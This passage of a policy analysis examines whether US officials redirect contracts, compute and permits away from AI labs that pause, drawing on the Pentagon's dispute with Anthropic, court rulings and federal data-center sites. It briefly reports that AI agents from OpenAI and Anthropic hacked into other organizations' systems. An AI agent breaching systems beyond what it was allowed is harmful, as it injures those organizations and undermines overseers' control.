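| Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Work on minimum standards for internal controls, but no limit on pace in the Accord |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Information sharing and an incident hotline with China |

Limits on the rate of progress, the one part that would directly slow American labs, are missing.

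### What statements reveal about conduct

No one would have predicted the Accord from Trump's September 14 posts alone. His administration's statements had been a poor guide to its actions before. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which announced the June vetting order, called him the "most forward leaning President on innovation" in American history. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reports that by the end of that month critics were attacking the White House for pushing for limits on the newest models.

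Officials' private opinions may also differ from their public ones. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) describes days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials after the preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The account is secondhand and relies on unnamed people, so it deserves little weight, but it fits the caution officials showed in June.

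A public statement shows which position an official is willing to defend to a particular audience. Trump had reasons to sound confident whatever he believed, because he was speaking seven weeks before an election and AI-related shares were slipping that day at the prospect of a slower buildout. Such statements don't show whether the Pentagon would cancel a contract or the Energy Department would hold up a permit, and none of the replies in September mentioned taking anything away from a lab that slowed down.

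Still, a president's statements can influence what officials do. An official who wanted to keep buying from a paused lab would find that harder to defend after the president had called the lab's reasons a hoax, and one who already disliked the lab could cite the president's words to justify acting against it. This effect is plausible but would be hard to detect from outside the government.

### Whether the warnings caused the change

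At least two other things probably explain the Accord better than Amodei's essay, which came out 17 days earlier.

The first is the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked into other organizations' systems, and Basu presents the Accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. The federal government was also already reviewing new models before the essay appeared. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a coalition of advocacy groups on September 9, asked Trump to publish the confidential framework behind his June order. Officials had evidently been worried enough to set up a review process without prompting from chief executives.

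The other explanation is the election on November 3. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Hashim and colleagues report that in another poll, 60% of voters wanted the country to slow down for safety even if China got ahead. Voters also objected to data centers near their homes. These concerns gave Republicans a reason to do something visible about AI, but it ranked only 22nd among the issues that mattered to voters, so the party had little reason to do anything that required sacrifice.

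What officials agreed to can help separate these explanations. If the essay had persuaded them, we'd expect some move to limit the pace of development. If they were reacting to the incidents, we'd expect promises about hacking and outside checks. If they were responding to the election, we'd expect something quick that demanded little of them. A one-page voluntary document with a promise about hacking, signed five weeks before the vote, fits the incidents and the election much better than the essay.

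The December 3 deadlines are harder to explain by the election, because they came a month after the vote. The administration may have been genuinely concerned by then, and it may also have wanted to show an incoming Democratic Congress that a tougher law was unnecessary.

The warnings may still have had an effect. The essay was partly a response to the Hugging Face attack, so the two causes aren't independent, and the chief executives told the public what the attack meant. It was also easier to get six competitors to sign a safety document after most of their leaders had publicly said they were worried. But officials seem to have acted mainly on what they could see for themselves. If that's right, they will take a lab's pause more seriously when it follows a public incident than when it is based on test results that only the lab's own staff have seen.

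### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern of one had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that he would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Anthropic also paused launches of new models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

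Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for an industry in which American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said the American lead over China was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the United States could lose six weeks of that lead only if Anthropic was at least six weeks ahead of every other American lab.

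The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a far smaller number in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). By its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5% to 7% of the delay's length. This estimate concerns when anyone reaches a dangerous level, not the size of the national lead. It makes sense that the effect is much shorter than the delay, because other labs kept training and Anthropic delayed only one run. If the estimate is about right, officials racing China had very little to be upset about, and people hoping for more time to make AI safe gained little.

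The reports by the Associated Press and Axios quote no official reaction to the delay. They don't mention the government moving any contract, permit or other support from Anthropic to a rival because of the delay, and no such move has come to light. On December 3 the White House included Anthropic in the auditing deadlines on the same terms as the other five companies.

This silence shouldn't reassure a lab very much. Only five days had passed by December 5, and agencies take much longer to change suppliers. They also don't have to announce why they picked one company over another. Anthropic is an unusual case too, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted it over a different dispute, so officials had less to take away. The delay was also so small that an official who fully accepted the race view could still see no reason to respond.

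The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. A one-day rise in a new stock could have many causes, but it contrasts with the fall in AI shares in September after the call for an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI didn't openly try to take advantage. Altman and Brockman published their own essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz.

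Sacks promised in September that labs would earn goodwill by slowing down without conditions. The November delay almost qualifies, since Anthropic didn't wait for permission or for its rivals. But Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also set out what a federal law should contain, so Sacks could still say the company was asking for something in return.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3 and take control in January 2027. Speaker Johnson, who has said that emergency regulation means losing to China, will presumably lose his post. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

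If a lab paused, hearings could help officials of either party tell a real warning from a commercial maneuver. At present officials largely have to take a company's word for why it stopped, and Sacks stressed that he couldn't see what the labs see. A committee with subpoena power could obtain the test results and question the researchers under oath.

A new law could change the meaning of a pause. Amodei wants Congress to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Under such a law, a lab that stopped at a threshold would be complying with federal policy, and its American rivals would have to stop at the same point. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but any bill would still need Trump's signature, and he said in November that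 he opposes robust regulation.

Congress also controls spending, so it could refuse to fund a program that favored a paused lab's rivals. It has much less influence over individual contracts, permits and export licenses. The president's appointees will keep making most of those decisions until January 2029.

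## Whether contracts move to rivals: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No US agency has openly taken work away from a lab for pausing. The closest case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, when the government moved military work to other labs after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its models. The lawsuits that followed made the negotiations public, so we know more about this case than about most purchasing decisions.

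### The quarrels of 2025

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about policy long before their contract dispute. In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban as too blunt in a New York Times op-ed in June, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In September, Anthropic endorsed a California bill that required large developers to publish their safety plans.

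In October Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied that the company agreed with the administration on much of AI policy, and cited its defense work as evidence.

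He had a point about the defense work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, two weeks after the Senate vote. In August it agreed to supply all three branches of government. The Pentagon had also given it a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. OpenAI, Google and xAI got Pentagon contracts with the same $200 million ceiling that summer, so Anthropic's advocacy hadn't put it at a disadvantage to them. That fall, around the time of Sacks's accusation, the Pentagon was discussing adding Anthropic's model Claude to another platform.

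This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that officials will tolerate a supplier's opinions as long as its product works and its terms don't get in their way. Sacks didn't control defense contracts, and Amodei later told employees, in a memo that leaked, that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation and hadn't supported Trump.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

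Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human input. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

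In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December, Amodei exchanged drafts by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The demand therefore applied to all the labs, but Anthropic was the one that refused.

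Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that none of them had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

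The two threats don't fit together well, because one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other implies that it is essential. They make more sense as two ways to get the same concession.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which went far beyond refusing to buy Claude.

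Four days later, on March 3, Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department would hardly have been finalizing a contract with Anthropic if it really believed the company might sabotage its systems.

### What each side said it was protecting

Anthropic defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. It defended its limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The weapons argument is mostly technical and could no longer apply once a better model exists. The surveillance argument is a political judgment about what the law ought to forbid, and it's easier to see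 why officials objected to a supplier making it. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

Officials mostly argued about who gets to decide how the military fights. Trump wrote that those decisions belong to the commander in chief, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer in the middle of an operation would understandably not want to wait for a software company's approval.

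Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

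Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made the general case for the government more carefully than Hegseth did. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that it can't become embedded in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That's a reasonable argument for buying from someone else, but a much weaker one for forbidding Boeing or Amazon to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

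The government's technical argument was its weakest. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. But a deployed model is a fixed file that Anthropic can't access, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

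### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in March, in two courts because the designations rested on two laws. The courts reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued an injunction against the government's measures on March 26. The injunction took effect a week later, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it on September 25.

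| | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2011 defense purchasing provision | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
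| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The legal results are compatible because the 2018 law defines a risk more broadly, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the judges disagreed about the facts. The appeals judges saw a company that had refused a contract term. Lin relied on the timing and wording of the government's actions. The limits had been in place for two years without complaint, nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons.

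The more worrying part of the appeals ruling for other labs is that good intentions don't protect a company from being labeled a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote off switch for Claude. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority also reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

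Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. People at the rival labs seem to have shared this worry. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and technology trade associations also filed in its support.

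The litigation could go on for years. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, noted that the government was expected to appeal its loss in San Francisco.

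Even a complete court victory would not win back the Pentagon's business for Anthropic. In the March injunction, Lin (2026) wrote that her order didn't require the department to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other providers, and in August she called the department "undisputedly free" to choose its vendor. The courts can limit how far the government goes in punishing a supplier, but they won't make the government buy from it. A lab that lost ordinary contracts after a pause would have very little to sue over unless officials had skipped a required procedure or were plainly punishing it for what it had said.

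### What moved to rivals

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said the deal respected similar principles, including human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance. Amodei told staff that its safeguards were "safety theater". According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, OpenAI and xAI had both accepted the Pentagon's demands.

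If Altman's description was accurate, the Pentagon was willing to work with a lab that shared some of Anthropic's concerns, as long as the contract let the military use the model for anything lawful. That suggests officials cared more about the contract's wording and who had the final say than about the two uses themselves.

Replacing Claude was slow. Claude had been the main AI system on the Pentagon's classified networks and was built into the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to plan and direct operations. Formal tests of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI began in early March with 25 of the department's heaviest users, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. The tests were still going on in late spring.

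On September 10 Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic and expected to finish by the end of the month. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael had a strong incentive to make the transition sound successful, and nobody outside the department can check the number. Still, the move is the clearest example so far of the US government transferring a frontier lab's work to its competitors because of a limit the lab set.

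The switch took more than six months, though, even with a presidential order, willing rivals and a secretary who wanted Anthropic gone. In early March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products, a deadline that expired at the beginning of September.

### What stayed

Mythos was much harder for the government to give up because of its hacking ability, and the NSA kept using it despite the ban. Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, report that senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said shutting this work down would have been "unilateral disarmament".

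Other agencies also resumed using Anthropic's services. NASA cut off at least some access to them after Trump's order, but by April it was reportedly deploying Mythos. The White House budget office was then preparing rules to let more agencies use the model. Lin's injunction had by then lifted the ban on civilian agencies using Anthropic's services, which made this easier, but it did not require any agency to adopt a new Anthropic model.

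The Air Force had the most trouble with its contractors. In mid-July it told many of the largest ones to remove all Anthropic products from the software they use for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk losing their Pentagon business. Sanger and colleagues report that within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now, and describe the reversal as part of a wider pattern of chaos in the government's handling of AI. The reversal might also have reflected how difficult it was to remove the products, since contractors had used Claude to write some of their software as well as to run it.

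The Pentagon replaced Claude where other labs' models were good enough, but kept Mythos where they weren't. How much a government needs a lab's best model seems to matter at least as much as how angry it is with the lab. The NSA's exception is especially strong evidence of this, because the agency is part of the same department that called Anthropic a threat.

### How much the contracts are worth

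Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. When the company raised money in February 2026, two weeks before the ban, it said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the contract was worth at most 0.7% of its revenue.

The agreement would have made just as little difference to a rival. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. If it had taken over Anthropic's whole agreement and the Pentagon had spent up to the ceiling, it would have gained about two days' revenue a year, which is too little for a lab to train its next model sooner. The last step in the chain, from redirected support to faster progress by rivals, looks very weak in this case.

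The ceilings leave out the money Anthropic earned from the Pentagon through Palantir and cloud providers. Defense and intelligence agencies have spent billions of dollars on AI altogether, according to Sanger and colleagues, and later contracts could be much larger than the first. Classified work may also give a lab experience, contacts and influence that don't show up in its revenue. But even if the total were ten times the ceiling, it would have been about 7% of Anthropic's revenue in February.

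Anthropic worried more about its other customers. It told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%. Even $2 billion, the lowest amount "multiple billions" could mean, is 20 times the annual value of the Pentagon agreement.

A contractor's incentives explain the difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, a company earns $1 billion a year from the Pentagon and gets $5 million a year of value from using Claude instead of the next best model. If it thinks keeping Claude creates even a 1% chance of losing its Pentagon work, the expected loss is $10 million, and it should switch. The government can make thousands of contractors nervous enough to switch at once, without paying them or proving anything.

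There were signs of this before Lin's injunction. Defense contractors began looking for ways to end their reliance on Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

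Lin struck down the order against all commercial activity, so the surviving designation is narrower. It keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them. But a company may find it simpler to drop a supplier than to separate its military work from everything else. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes "the uncertainty to contractors".

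Anthropic's estimate deserves some skepticism because the company needed to show the court that it was in danger. In April, the D.C. Circuit described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. And Anthropic's business didn't shrink. In early April, less than six weeks after the ban, the company said its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, over twice the figure it had given in February. By November it was able to sell shares to the public.

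This growth suggests that a lab with strong commercial demand can survive losing the US military as a customer. A smaller lab, or one that depended on a few large defense contractors, might not. The growth doesn't prove that the designation was harmless, since Anthropic might have grown faster without it, and the injunction began protecting the company in early April.

### How far the case applies to a pause

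Officials should find a pause easier to accept than a usage limit, which refuses a customer something it wants now. A pause withholds a model that doesn't exist yet, so an agency can keep using the one it has without having to call the supplier in the middle of an operation. Hegseth could accuse Anthropic of putting its terms of service above soldiers' lives, but it would be harder to say that of a company that was withholding the same model from every customer.

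But Trump and Hegseth were angriest about a private company having a veto, and a pause could look like a veto too. If that was their real objection, it wouldn't help a lab much that it was withholding a future model rather than restricting how the government uses a current one. It would help if the lab didn't present the pause as a judgment about what the government should have.

The law that the D.C. Circuit applied also fits a pause poorly. The judges upheld the designation because Anthropic could manipulate Claude in ways that denied the Pentagon some of its functions. A lab that leaves its current model alone and doesn't train another isn't manipulating anything. However, the remark about systems "trapped in amber" suggests that the judges see regular new versions as part of what the Pentagon needs, and a long pause would stop those. This probably isn't enough to make a pausing lab a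 supply-chain risk, but it would be an ordinary reason to buy from another supplier.

The risk to a pausing lab also depends on which court is right about why the Pentagon acted. If Lin is right that officials were punishing public criticism, a lab would be in most danger when it campaigned about its pause, though it would then have a good claim in court. If the D.C. Circuit is right that they were reacting to a refused contract term, a lab could say what it liked but would be in danger if it refused a Pentagon request for a better model. The quarrels of 2025 fit the second explanation somewhat better, because Anthropic had criticized the administration's policies for months without losing contracts. But both explanations could be right. The Pentagon may have wanted a new supplier because of the refusal, and tried to turn every other customer against Anthropic because of the publicity.

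A lab that pauses is at first less likely to lose contracts than Anthropic was. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, rivals could immediately offer a comparable model without them, but a pausing lab's rivals have nothing better to offer until their next release, so an agency has no practical reason to switch on the first day. If moving most of the classified work took over six months with the president demanding it, a six-week pause would end long before a reluctant agency had moved much.

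This advantage disappears as the pause gets longer. Anthropic kept its place at the NSA because nobody else could offer anything as good as Mythos. A lab that stopped for a year would probably lose this protection, since a rival would have caught up by then. If it lost the customer because its model was worse, that would be market loss rather than redirected support, but officials who resented the pause would also no longer have a reason to hold back. A usage limit doesn't have this problem, because the lab can keep improving its models while it argues about the terms.

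Anthropic is also only one lab, and its relationship with the administration is unusually bad. The Commerce Department's export controls in June added to the quarrel over military use. OpenAI, whose president had given generously to a pro-Trump committee, stopped training twice in the months after it took on Pentagon work, and there are no reports that it lost any of that work as a result. The Pentagon may have meant its treatment of Anthropic to teach labs not to put their own judgment ahead of the government's, but it didn't deter either company from slowing down. OpenAI slowed down even though it had more defense business to lose. Nine months after the ban, Anthropic delayed its next training run while it was still fighting the designation in court.

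## Whether compute, energy and permits go to developers that keep scaling

Military contracts were too small to help Anthropic's rivals train their next models sooner. Chips and electricity could matter much more, because a lab short of either can't train a larger model however many contracts it wins. If officials could move them from a pausing lab to its rivals, a pause might speed the rivals up.

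Private companies own nearly all the data centers, chips and power plants that labs use. The government mostly controls permission to build, some land and some financing. Officials can therefore influence what a lab will have in a few years much more easily than they can take away what it has now.

### Help for everyone and help for one company

A large data center needs a site, permits, a grid connection, a lot of electricity, chips and money. The federal government can help with most of these either by changing the rules for every builder or by picking a particular company:

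| Type of help | Open to any builder | Chosen for one company |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Shorter environmental reviews for all large projects | An agency hurries one application |
| Federal land | None, since each site goes to someone | A lease to one developer |
| Grid connections | Rules that shorten the wait for all large users | Pressure on a utility to connect one campus first |
| Power plants | Looser rules for new gas or nuclear plants | Money for a plant that serves one campus |
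| Loans and tax breaks | A tax break for all data centers | A loan or guarantee for one project |
| Chip exports | Limits on foreign sales, which may leave more chips for American buyers | A license to equip one company's data center abroad |
| Tariffs | An exemption for all imported servers | An exemption for one importer |
| Equity | None | Government purchase of a company's shares |

Officials can redirect only the help in the last column. They can't use general help to single out a lab for pausing, but labs that keep building benefit more from it. Suppose faster permits bring every new data center forward by six months. A lab with three under construction gains six months on each, while a lab that has canceled its data centers gains nothing, even if no official objects to the cancellation.

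But a lab can stop training without canceling its new data centers. It can use them to serve customers, and it will want them when it starts training again. General help would put a pausing lab at a disadvantage mainly if the pause lasted so long, or worried investors so much, that the lab stopped building too.

### What Washington offered in 2025

Six days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three federal sites each where companies could build data centers capable of training frontier models. The companies would pay all the costs, including a market rent for the land, and buy enough new clean power for their needs. The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) also lists safety and security conditions that Biden wanted in the leases, as far as the law allowed:

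- Tenants would follow government-selected standards for protecting their facilities and model weights.
- They would sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute on research and tests of models developed or run at the site, to look for national security and other significant risks.
- They would report who was investing in the project, and limit the role of anyone the two departments objected to on security grounds.
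- They would work with the government on recurring assessments of what their models meant for national security.

These conditions could have helped a lab that later paused. If the lab said a model was too dangerous to develop further, officials might already have tested an earlier version, and so wouldn't have had to rely on the lab's word.

The leasing terms in Biden's order favored labs that kept scaling. Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned for the site, and officials would consider the quality of those plans when choosing winners. The leases would set a target of full operation by the end of 2027. A company that expected to stop training for a year would have been a less attractive tenant.

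A week after Biden signed the order, Trump announced the Stargate Project at the White House beside Sam Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison. Fortune (2025) reported that it was Trump's first full day in office. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, provided the first equity. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention public money.

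Trump's contribution that day was political backing for one lab, OpenAI. It may have helped the company with investors and local officials, but nobody can say by how much. Political backing is the easiest kind of support for a president to withdraw, because doing so requires no formal procedure. OpenAI had more of it than most labs and still paused.

On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with a shorter one on permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). A company of this size could easily meet the new order's criteria. A data center project qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, has at least $500 million committed by its sponsor, or protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can also designate projects that meet none of these tests.

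In an executive order, Trump told agencies to speed up environmental reviews for qualifying projects and offer them federal land. He also told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to fund the projects, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what they produce. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, officials will presume that the funding doesn't trigger an environmental review. The order doesn't provide money, so agencies depend on what Congress has given them.

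The new order dropped all of Biden's conditions on model tests, weight security and investors. They might not have made much difference, because they applied only to companies on federal sites. The Energy Department also never tried them out, because it opened its first competition for a site, at Idaho National Laboratory, in September 2025 under Trump, according to its *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). But the condition on weight security addressed a problem that labs still have, and Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to fix it.

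The new order is more neutral about pauses than Biden's was. It covers data centers for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Inference means running finished models for users, so a lab that had stopped all training could qualify on the same terms as one training at full speed.

The order's clause on federal land is the part officials could most easily use against a pausing lab. It requires the Interior and Energy Departments to consult the Commerce Department about which sponsors get federal sites. That gives a say to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who imposed the export controls on Anthropic, though the order doesn't tell him to consider whether a company has paused.

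### Who got the federal sites

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025 and then chose four of them for competitions, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The largest project so far is at none of those four. It is at Portsmouth in southern Ohio, where the government used to enrich uranium. By late summer 2026 the main projects stood as follows:

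| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | 10 gigawatts | First 0.8 gigawatts expected in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra Energy supplying power | 1.8 gigawatts | Completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Negotiating a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Department not accepting the proposals it had invited |

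One gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), so the Ohio campus alone would use as much electricity as 7.5 million homes.

The developers are investment, energy and engineering companies, not AI labs. They will need tenants, and the announcements for Kentucky and South Carolina don't name any. This makes it awkward to use federal land to punish or reward a lab. Officials who wanted to keep a pausing lab out of Paducah would have to persuade Brookfield to turn down a customer, or write the restriction into Brookfield's lease.

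Portsmouth is the clearest case of the government supporting chosen companies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes an agreement with SoftBank and a local utility and mentions no competing bids. The agreement funds gas power plants with $33.3 billion of Japanese money that the administration obtained in a trade deal. SB Energy agreed to spend another $4.2 billion on transmission lines. SoftBank is also OpenAI's lead partner in Stargate, and OpenAI unsurprisingly became the main tenant.

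On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would lease about 8 gigawatts of the proposed data center campus for 20 years (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The next day it published its detailed account of the July halt, while some of its training was still on hold. So a lab that had recently paused was about to benefit most from the biggest federal site.

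That is weak evidence against the idea that officials would steer compute to labs that keep scaling. The government had made its deal with SoftBank in March, and the press was reporting OpenAI's lease talks in June, before the halt, so officials would have had to break up an advanced project to punish OpenAI. It's also unclear how much OpenAI's first buildings will depend on federal land. Forster reports that SB Energy's permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant.

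The Energy Department sees the sites as part of the race. Its web page for data center developers, *Powering America's AI Future*, calls AI dominance "essential" and links leadership in AI to control of military power. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the Ohio and Kentucky projects were meant to "ensure the United States wins the AI race".

But officials also have to please the communities that host data centers. The Department of Energy promises about 8,000 construction jobs in Kentucky in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), which quotes Republican congressman Andy Barr saying he personally lobbied Wright for the project. OpenAI expects its Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs. Canceling a project because its tenant had paused training would hurt local workers and their representatives long before it hurt the lab.

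This may explain the conditions the administration does attach. Under Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, developers pay for new power plants and lines so that households don't. The Ohio and Kentucky announcements both mention the pledge, but neither mentions testing AI models or protecting their weights. The leases may contain such terms, although the July 2025 order doesn't require them.

The Department of Energy promoted two sites in Oak Ridge in October 2025 and later shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Nothing suggests that this had to do with a pause. But if a pausing lab had been among the bidders, outsiders would have had trouble telling whether the department was punishing it or had just changed its plans.

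### What happens to the chips when a lab pauses

A pausing lab's existing chips could help its rivals sooner than any new federal site could. Suppose a lab leases 1 gigawatt of data center capacity, sets aside 400 megawatts for its next training run, and then postpones the run for six weeks.

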